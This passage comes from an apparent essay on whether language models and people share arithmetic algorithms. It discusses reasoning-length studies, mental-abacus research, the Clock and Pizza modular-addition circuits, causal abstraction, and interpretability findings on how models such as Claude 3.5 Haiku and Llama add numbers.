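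Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the written steps might not produce the answers. They varied the length of the reasoning text of another reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, on six of the tasks, and in one condition they removed the text altogether. This made little difference to accuracy in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked examples, so the model may have learned how long an answer to a hard problem usually is.

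Hu and Wang tested the same model and a smaller one on 168 arithmetic problems that 60 people had also solved. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that required a carry with sums that didn't, two-number with three-number sums, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. Across two models, two formats (numerals and words) and three reasoning-effort settings, this gave 48 comparisons. In 47, the models wrote more on the problems expected to be harder. People were reliably slower when a sum in numerals required a carry, but not when the sum was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A general tendency to write at length would not explain such a specific match.

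However, the 48 comparisons are not independent. On arithmetic, changing the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, so the three settings nearly repeat one result, and Hu and Wang can't conclude much from the match with human times staying stable across them. They also disagree about one-digit and two-digit sums with Vankov and colleagues, who used only 12 problems and so could have missed a small difference.

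An earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Hu and Wang describe, gives better evidence that the correlation with human times is not just due to a habit of writing long texts. Engineers often train a small model to imitate the reasoning text of a larger one. Models trained this way still wrote long texts, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. So learning to write in the style of a reasoning model is not enough to track human times well.

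None of this shows that the models and people use the same algorithm. Nearly any step-by-step method needs more steps to add three numbers than two, and a method that handles carries separately needs an extra step for each carry, so the shared pattern may come from the problems. In the debate that followed their study, de Varda and colleagues themselves placed the match at a "rational rather than algorithmic level", meaning that it concerns how a system should spend effort given what a problem demands. Another critic, Marin Dujmović, compared inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour to making the same inference about a bird and a car, which both take longer to travel longer distances but move in quite different ways.

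The content of the text might be more informative than its length. If a model writes "7 plus 5 is 12, carry the 1" and relies on this to get the answer, it shares the pupil's algorithm at the layer of written steps, whatever the network does to produce each word. But the accuracy gpt-oss-120b kept without its reasoning text suggests that it often did not need those steps on these tasks. De Varda also told MIT News that the models' text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and concluded that the actual computation probably happens elsewhere.

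McDermott gives a more extreme case in his discussion of lookup tables. He points out that a judge could expose Block's machine by asking it to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203, because a person would usually take longer over the division. His remedy is to store a delay with each reply. The machine would then reproduce human times perfectly without taking any of the human steps. Because times can match for many reasons, a match is weaker evidence that two systems take the same steps than a mismatch is that they take different ones. The adding network and people differ in which problems take them longer, so they are unlikely to be taking the same steps.

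### The mental abacus

People who learn to calculate on an abacus can eventually do it without one, by moving imaginary beads. Comparing them with people who add with digits is a useful test because much more is held constant than in a comparison between a human and an AI system. Both groups have the same type of brain, use arithmetic for much the same purposes, and often go to the same schools.

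On a Japanese abacus, each column has one upper bead worth five and four lower beads worth one each. To add 2 to 1, the user pushes up two more lower beads. To add 4 to 3, the user has only one lower bead free, so they add 5 by bringing down the upper bead and subtract 1 by lowering one of the raised beads. Someone who works with digits recalls each of these sums as a single fact.

Pylyshyn's tests separate the two groups. James Stigler (1984), in *"Mental Abacus"*, studied children in Taiwan who had trained on the abacus. They took longer on mental sums that would need more bead movements on a real abacus. They also made errors of exactly five in a column, as one would expect if an upper bead were in the wrong position. The school method does not make errors of five especially likely.

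In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India and concluded that mental abacus users keep the imagined abacus in visual memory as a series of columns, each stored as a unit, which limits how many columns a user can handle. A distracting verbal task interfered relatively little with practised users but did interfere with people who had not learned the technique. This fits DeCaro and colleagues' finding that worry harmed performance mainly on problems that people tend to solve by talking to themselves.

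Both groups can add by any ordinary standard, and a teacher would give them the same marks. If they share a cognitive kind despite using different algorithms, then sharing a kind does not require the same algorithm.

A defender of the algorithmic level has two possible answers. The more radical is that the groups don't share a kind and that "adding" is just a loose everyday word. This can happen, as Khalidi warns about the word "memory". Findings about typical errors and verbal distraction don't carry over from one group to the other, so for those inferences the groups belong to different kinds. But other findings should carry over. Someone in either group who understands a bill can check it, notice that two items have swapped places without changing the total, and apply the method to prices they have never seen. These facts concern what a person can do with addition, so they aren't true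 by its definition.

The other answer is that the two groups do share an algorithm if we describe it in less detail. Both represent numbers in columns by powers of ten, work on one column at a time, and carry when a column overflows. For 55 + 71 modulo 113, both reach 126 and then subtract 113. Described this way, they differ only in how they represent a digit and combine two digits. The adding network has no columns and never represents 126, so it would still be outside the kind.

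This second answer weakens the abacus as a counterexample, but it does not cover every way people add. A young child who works out 5 + 3 by counting on three fingers uses no columns, and neither does someone who adds five hours to ten o'clock by picturing the hand going round. To include them, the defender would have to describe the shared algorithm as loosely as "some procedure that gets from two numbers to their sum", and that description no longer excludes the network.

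### An algorithm of the right sort

A middle position is that members of a kind may use different algorithms, but only algorithms of the right sort. This would exclude lookup tables and include Block's Martians, abacus users and perhaps the adding network. The difficulty is saying what makes an algorithm the right sort.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three forms of it. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, so that "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" activate the same internal representation. State-of-the-world understanding connects these representations into facts. Principled understanding connects the facts through a rule, and their main example is the trigonometric circuit in Nanda and colleagues'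 network.

Beckmann and Queloz contrast the trigonometric circuit with a simpler one called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text and "Michael" appears again, the induction head makes "Jordan" a likely next word. This procedure is general, since it works just as well on random symbols, but Beckmann and Queloz think it falls short of principled understanding because it does not embody a principle that connects facts. The trigonometric circuit does embody such a principle, because it replaces a large collection of separate sums with one method that produces all of them, including sums missing from the training data.

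Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding. The identities it relies on are true, they unify many facts, and they allow correct answers in new cases. They also count the circuit's simplicity in its favour and describe weight decay as a "pursuit of simplicity". This part is less convincing, because the researchers imposed weight decay on the network. A pupil who looks for a shorter method because the long one is tedious pursues simplicity in a fuller sense.

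Their account fits the middle position well because more than one rule can connect the same facts. The person's method and the network's share no steps, but both count as principled, while the complete table does not.

The contrast between rules and stored cases is a matter of degree, however. Every method of adding looks something up.

| Method | What it stores | Number of sums that use one stored item |
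|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 12,769 answers | 1 |
| Trigonometric algorithm | Cosines and sines for each of 113 numbers | 225 |
| School method | 100 sums of two digits | No limit, because numbers can have any number of digits |

The school method ranks as the most principled, which seems right because it also works for numbers that the network has no symbols for. The network ranks in between. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a related limit when they call the network's understanding "crystallized", because training has fixed the circuit and it can't adapt to a new kind of problem.

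Judging a system by how much it uses each stored item also avoids confusing the size of a network with the size of its algorithm. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should have to be reasonably compact to pass the Turing test, so that it compresses information about the world. Counted by its weights, the adding network compresses nothing, since it has more than 200,000 of them and the complete table has only 12,769 entries. But the algorithm it learned needs only a cosine and a sine at each of five frequencies for each number, or 1,130 values in all. The number of these values grows in proportion to the modulus if the number of frequencies stays the same, while a complete table grows with the square of the modulus.

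Replacing cases with a rule can't be enough, though. Block describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to make a robot act as that person would. It stores no conversations and applies general laws to new situations, but Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, because it calculates the paths of particles rather than thinking about the conversation. He admits that his argument here is incomplete. If he is right, the rule has to concern the subject matter. The trigonometric circuit's rule arguably does, because going round a circle in 113 equal steps has the same structure as addition modulo 113.

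### Is this still the algorithmic level?

On this finite task, using a rule is not a computational property, because the completed table gives the same answers as the network on every pair, and the two differ only in how they work. Rule use shows up in behaviour only when researchers withhold some of the sums. A system that can extend what it has learned to new pairs then computes a different function from one that can't.

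It doesn't fully specify an algorithm either, since adding angles, carrying digits and moving beads all have it but use different representations and steps. It belongs to a level of description coarser than Marr's middle level but finer than the function alone. Such a level is less strange if algorithms are themselves defined by function, as Weiskopf argues, because functional descriptions can be more or less detailed. In the terms of Chandaria and colleagues, the critical level for principled addition would be between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

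For Beckmann and Queloz, principled understanding may depend partly on how a system learned its algorithm. They say it appears when a model "discovers and implements" a procedure. A cash register implements a procedure for addition, and its carrying mechanism reuses each digit sum, but its designers discovered the procedure. If implementing the procedure is enough, the cash register has principled understanding of addition. If the system must also discover it, two systems running the same algorithm could differ in whether they understand, because they learned it differently.

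## When do two networks run the same algorithm?

If an AI system and a person must share an algorithm to share a cognitive kind, we need a way to tell whether they do. This is hard even for two small networks that learned the same arithmetic task. Researchers have described at least two methods in networks that do modular addition, but they disagree about whether these are different algorithms.

### The Clock and the Pizza

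Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the trigonometric algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the "Clock" and described another, the "Pizza". Both begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). To add a and b, the Clock then multiplies sines and cosines to find the point at the combined angle, w(a+b). The Pizza averages the coordinates of the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

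On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. If 12 is at 0 degrees and each hour is 30 degrees further round, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the angle for 1. The Pizza method averages their coordinates, (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1), to get the midpoint (0.25, 0.067), which is at 15 degrees, half the angle for 1. The sum 9 + 4 is also 1, but its midpoint is (−0.25, −0.067), at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390, or 30 again. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line the midpoint is on.

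The network can approximately double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any angle t. For 10 + 3, the example formulas from Zhong and colleagues produce about 27 degrees, which is still closest to 1. Absolute values are easy for these networks because each neuron passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. If one neuron receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|.

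At a single frequency, the two methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums differ. Networks get round this by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

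Zhong and colleagues used these differences to build two measures. Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among sums with the same a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as it should in the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of small changes to the first number's coordinates with the effect of the same changes to the second's. The effects are identical in the Pizza, because only the sum of the coordinates matters, but they generally differ in the Clock, because the effect of changing one number depends on what it is multiplied by.

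The measures clearly separated two networks with different forms of attention, the mechanism that combines information about the two numbers. In one network, attention always weighted both numbers equally. In the other, it could learn weights that depended on the numbers, which lets a network multiply.

| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
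| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The two methods therefore lead to different mistakes. They are different algorithms by Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, because multiplying and taking absolute values are different basic operations.

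Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of learned attention. As the amount increased, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to switch. Near the boundary, some networks may use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles by the researchers' strict criterion, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out in detail how these networks add.

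### Do the two designs learn the same method?

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The argument starts by modelling the signal each neuron receives, before the neuron sets negative values to zero, as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are the phases that shift the two waves. This formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b without multiplying them.

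They prove that the phases then determine what a group of neurons with the same frequency can represent. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group depends only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of numbers they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two numbers' positions separate, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock would need the combinations to lie on a single circle at this stage, which can't happen in either case.

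In hundreds of trained networks, the phases of most neurons were equal or nearly equal under both forms of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two quantities accounted for over 99% of the variation in the signals to a group of neurons, and the plotted points formed a disc. The result from the Clock network is their best evidence, because Zhong and colleagues had classified that network as a Clock.

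However, the measurements do not show that the two designs are the same, and the paper's heading for these results includes the word "nearly". The researchers compared the designs using a distance between distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. For the phases, the distance between constant and learned attention was small but statistically significant, at 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and a design that keeps the two numbers separate. The distance between constant and learned attention was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. The researchers call the latter a very strong difference in their table, but conclude in an appendix that the two forms of attention are very close on all measures.

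The same appendix also complicates the comparison with the Pizza. On gradient symmetricity, both forms of attention were even further from a network that just adds the two numbers' coordinates, although the main text groups all three designs together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons under learned attention receive a wave in a + b as well as the two separate waves. Learned attention therefore does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires, even if most of the signal has the Pizza's form.

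The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely doesn't look like a pure Pizza either. Two of its attention heads multiply waves of the same frequency, as the Clock requires. Waves in a + b also explained at least 93% of the variance in the activity that determined the answer. In a pure Pizza, they could explain only about 81%, because that activity would also depend on a − b. Neurons with independent phases might also produce a good fit, so the high figure doesn't prove that the network multiplied before its neurons acted. Together with the attention heads, though, it suggests that the Clock description was at least partly right.

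*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that networks can multiply in this way, using a different type of model that generates images by removing noise from them. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. When each letter had one fixed image, the signals entering the neurons were mainly products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and the separate waves had largely disappeared. The products also had the signs and pairings that the trigonometric identities require. The claim that the Clock does not occur in practice is therefore too general, though it may be roughly true of the designs and training settings that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested.

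### One template for many networks

In an earlier paper, several of the same researchers described the networks in less detail. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. In this case, the remainders on dividing by 7 and by 13 together identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results. The numbers with a given remainder form an evenly spaced set called a coset, and the answer is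 the only number in both cosets.

A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this, but each frequency still does something similar. In Nanda and colleagues' network, frequency 14 puts numbers that differ by 8 almost next to each other, so for 55 + 71 it gives high scores to the right answer, 13, but also to 5, 21 and a few others. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The other frequencies give high scores to different sets, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

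They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for modulus 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For modulus 12,769, which is 113 squared, the number needed doubles to eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in both Clock and Pizza designs. For modulus 66, which is not prime, networks also tended to prefer frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. This supports the comparison with the theorem, because the networks could have solved the task without favouring those frequencies.

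The Clock and the Pizza still differ under this result. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template, like a search procedure that one programmer implements with a list and another with a queue, and they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can implement it. Nguyen also treats the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms, while crediting McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

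In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the template at Marr's computational level. That seems to be a mistake by Marr's definitions, because the template partly describes how a network finds the answer. A complete lookup table computes the same function without narrowing down the possible answers, so it matches the networks at the computational level but does not follow the template. The template is better understood as an algorithmic description that leaves out how a network combines the two numbers. The template also excludes a person who adds 55 and 71 and then subtracts 113, but it comes close to including a mathematician who adds modulo 91 by working with remainders modulo 7 and 13.

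### The dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of these and has to identify the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks turn each permutation into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the two matrices. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, giving a total that is highest when the candidate is correct. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations of a circle and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case. In the permutation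 network studied most closely, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on test pairs by 70%. Other networks used the same general method with different families, much as modular addition networks use different frequencies.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons divide the permutations into cosets, for example by which object ends up in first place. One neuron's inputs might cancel out exactly when the combined permutation puts object 5 first. If that neuron is active, the answer does not put object 5 first. A network with neurons for all 25 pairings of an object with a place can find the right permutation by elimination.

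Both accounts were partly right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in the neurons, but neither account explained precisely how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, and the cosets arise because some permutations leave a given vector in place. Their account also explains why networks learn one family of matrices more often than another of the same size. The less common family needs a larger set of vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

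Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should make this possible, because it shows which inputs are alike and need no separate check. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for about half the networks, and when the researchers looked inside these, they found that many deviated from the account. A program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network, though this may be partly because the researchers made it too cautious.

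They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was false, and the results pointed in the same direction. An account can therefore fit the results of a series of interventions and still be wrong, at least if the interventions test only some of what it implies.

### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to use interventions, and Geiger and colleagues use it to explain what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. A researcher first maps each variable in a proposed algorithm to an internal state of the network. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching state.

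For example, in Geiger and colleagues' task about pairs of shapes and faces, the proposed algorithm judges whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two judgements agree. Suppose a network answers "yes" when both pairs match. A researcher replaces the state that supposedly holds the first judgement with the state from another case, where the first pair doesn't match. If the network runs the algorithm, its answer should change to "no". If swaps like this always have the expected effect, the network passes the test.

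This test is much stricter than comparing answers, but it doesn't guarantee a unique result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could pass as causal abstractions of the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of a network's activity. Several circuits could also reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

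Two different algorithms can compute the function "exactly one of A and B is true". The first checks that at least one is true and that they are not both true. The second checks for "A without B" and for "B without A". They give the same answers but have different intermediate results. If a network's internal states respond to interventions as both algorithms predict, those interventions give no reason to choose between them.

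A further problem is that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They also demonstrated it with language models that still had random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, yet with a sufficiently flexible mapping they matched an algorithm for it in every intervention.

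At an early stage, the adding network still holds separate angles for 55 and 71. A complicated enough mapping could use them to calculate the digits, the carries and the ordinary sum, 126. A researcher might then conclude that the network uses the school method, even though the mapping did most of the arithmetic. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which can add up and rescale the network's values but do little other calculation. This restriction assumes that networks store information in a form that linear mappings can read, an assumption that isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction.

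A restriction on mappings is still reasonable if it has independent support, and there is quite a lot for the angles in the adding network. Simple combinations of the network's values follow sines and cosines closely, and removing those combinations ruins its performance. Nothing comparable supports a complicated mapping that reads off a carry. Causal abstraction is therefore useful for comparing algorithms only when combined with an account of what may count as a representation.

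### Is there a fact about which algorithm it is?

Some of these difficulties show only that it is hard to discover which algorithm a network runs, not that there is no fact about it. For example, a network's attention heads either multiply two waves or they don't, and researchers can find out by measuring the network's weights and activity. The permutation networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain also solve the task by some process, even though nobody has described it adequately.

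Such questions are much harder to answer for larger models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. That difficulty is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a large model and a person share an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

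Even if researchers knew all the weights and exactly how much each network multiplies and how much it averages, they could still disagree about whether to call the Clock and the Pizza two algorithms or two versions of one, and no further measurement would settle it. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2009) argues that this is a general problem. It concludes that an algorithm can't be defined as a class of equivalent programs, because no suitable equivalence relation exists.

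People can disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm, as with two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 21 and 6, one can subtract 6 repeatedly until 3 is left, or divide 21 by 6 and keep the remainder, which is also 3. A mathematician might call these the same method, while a programmer who cares about speed might not, since the subtractions take far longer when one number is much larger than the other. Also, if program A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C. So if minor changes never produced a new algorithm, very different programs would count as the same one, because a long series of minor changes can turn one into the other.

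The networks with intermediate amounts of attention raise this difficulty for the Clock and the Pizza. If no tiny increase in learned attention ever changed the algorithm, the networks at the two ends of the range would have to run the same one. That conclusion would be a mistake, because a category can have clear members without a sharp boundary. Red and yellow are different colors even though there are many shades of orange between them, and we can distinguish a lookup table from the school method without a perfect definition of "algorithm".

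The findings of Méloux and colleagues could belong on either side of this distinction. If two algorithms pass the same test but predict different results for some further intervention, at most one of them fits the network, and the first test was too weak. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention on the network, there may be no further fact that makes one correct and the other wrong. Both would then be accurate descriptions, and a researcher could choose the simpler one.

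To use "the same algorithm" as a criterion for shared cognitive kinds, we therefore have to state the level of detail at which we compare algorithms. In the verdicts below, we assume that the networks use the Clock and Pizza algorithms as Zhong and colleagues describe them, and that the person uses the taught method.

| What the description specifies | Clock and Pizza | Either network and the person |
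|---|---|---|
| A rule that covers many sums, instead of a stored answer for each | Same | Same |
| Narrowing down the answer with several approximate cosets | Same | Different |
| Placing numbers on circles and scoring every candidate | Same | Different |
| How the positions of the two numbers are combined | Different | Different |

The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza concerns only the two networks in the last row. Whichever side is right, the person and the network share an algorithm only under a description too broad to specify the steps either of them takes.

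## What do large language models do when they add?

The Clock and Pizza networks can only add. A large language model learns to predict text and gains some ability to add in the process. It can also answer questions about how it adds, so researchers can compare its description with what they find inside it.

### One model's route to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that it works along two paths at once, rather than recalling a memorised table of sums or using the method taught in school. One path estimates the size of the sum, at around 92. The other works out the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

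The second path relies on a stored fact about 6 and 9, much as adults rely on remembered sums of single digits. Claude's method differs more from the school method in the tens. A pupil gets the 9 there by carrying 1 from the units column, while Claude gets it from the estimate. The estimate has to be within five of the right answer, or the nearest number ending in 5 will be 85 or 105. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets 85, but that mistake always makes a sum too small, whereas a poor estimate could make it too small or too large.

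This account is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

### What the model's explanation shows

When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. If so, the model's explanation need not describe the method it used.

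The mismatch shows that Claude's description is poor evidence of which algorithm produced the answer. It doesn't show that Claude lacks any grasp of carrying, since the description gives a correct way to add 36 and 59. It also doesn't show that Claude was lying. Lying would require some internal record of the real method that the description concealed, and the researchers reported no sign of such a record for this sum.

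Psychologists have long known that people, too, can give confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour, and an adult who recalls that 6 + 9 is 15 can't say how their memory produced it. But experiments on working memory and pressure by Beilock, DeCaro and colleagues independently support some of what people report about arithmetic. A person who claims to have carried a digit may be wrong, but we have more reason to believe them than to believe Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

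### Numbers on a helix

The waves in the small networks also appear in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and as angles on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line combined with the circle that repeats every 10 makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step is directly above the one ten steps before. Adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the following results.

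| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What the total indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The small network's frequencies depended on its random starting weights, but these periods suit decimal notation. The line is useful because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. The numbers 26 and 126 have the same angles on all four circles, so the angles alone can't distinguish them.

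To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and recorded its internal state for the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number and inserted either the recorded state or a helix fitted to it. If the helix contains the information the model needs, inserting it should make the answer to the original sum more likely. In GPT-J, the recorded state raised that answer's score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a fitted polynomial curve by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the state impaired the model about as much as removing the whole state.

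In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which they suspect uses the trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza differ on this step, so the evidence for the helix is much stronger than the evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods in a model. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

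### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. This sounds like the opposite conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one of its neurons responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of each number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron is enough to pick out 158, but their combined effect gives it the highest score.

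Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5% of each layer's total, were enough to get the answers right. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to recognisable rules about ranges, remainders or patterns of digits. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that the rule applied to from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

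They also found that the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. A shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had, on average, more relevant rules.

A bag of heuristics is an algorithm by Marr's definition, despite the paper's title, because it has representations and steps for transforming them. Nikankin and colleagues use the title to mean that the models lack a single general procedure like the one children learn. They note that the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one symbol, and that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

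### How far the two accounts conflict

Both studies found that a small share of the neurons does most of the computation, much of it in the middle and later layers. They also found some of the same patterns. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 can be described as following a rule or as responding at one point on a circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but argue that these are only part of the mechanism. The studies mainly disagree about whether the neurons work together as parts of one procedure.

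*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of them do. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that are especially important for addition. The neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the model's state in a direction on its group's circle, and together the pushes point to the angle for the right answer. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

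So neurons that each look like a separate rule can together carry out a trigonometric calculation. This supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of that layer, but it doesn't explain every heuristic. A neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't fit a wave that repeats every 100, since the wave would also peak between 50 and 80. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with longer periods, because when they kept only the 28 neurons in that layer, the model did worst when both numbers were large. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

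Anthropic's account of 36 + 59 is compatible with both descriptions. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and longer periods or a line could give the approximate size. But Anthropic studied a different model with different tools, so the resemblance doesn't show that Claude uses a helix.

### Six months after August

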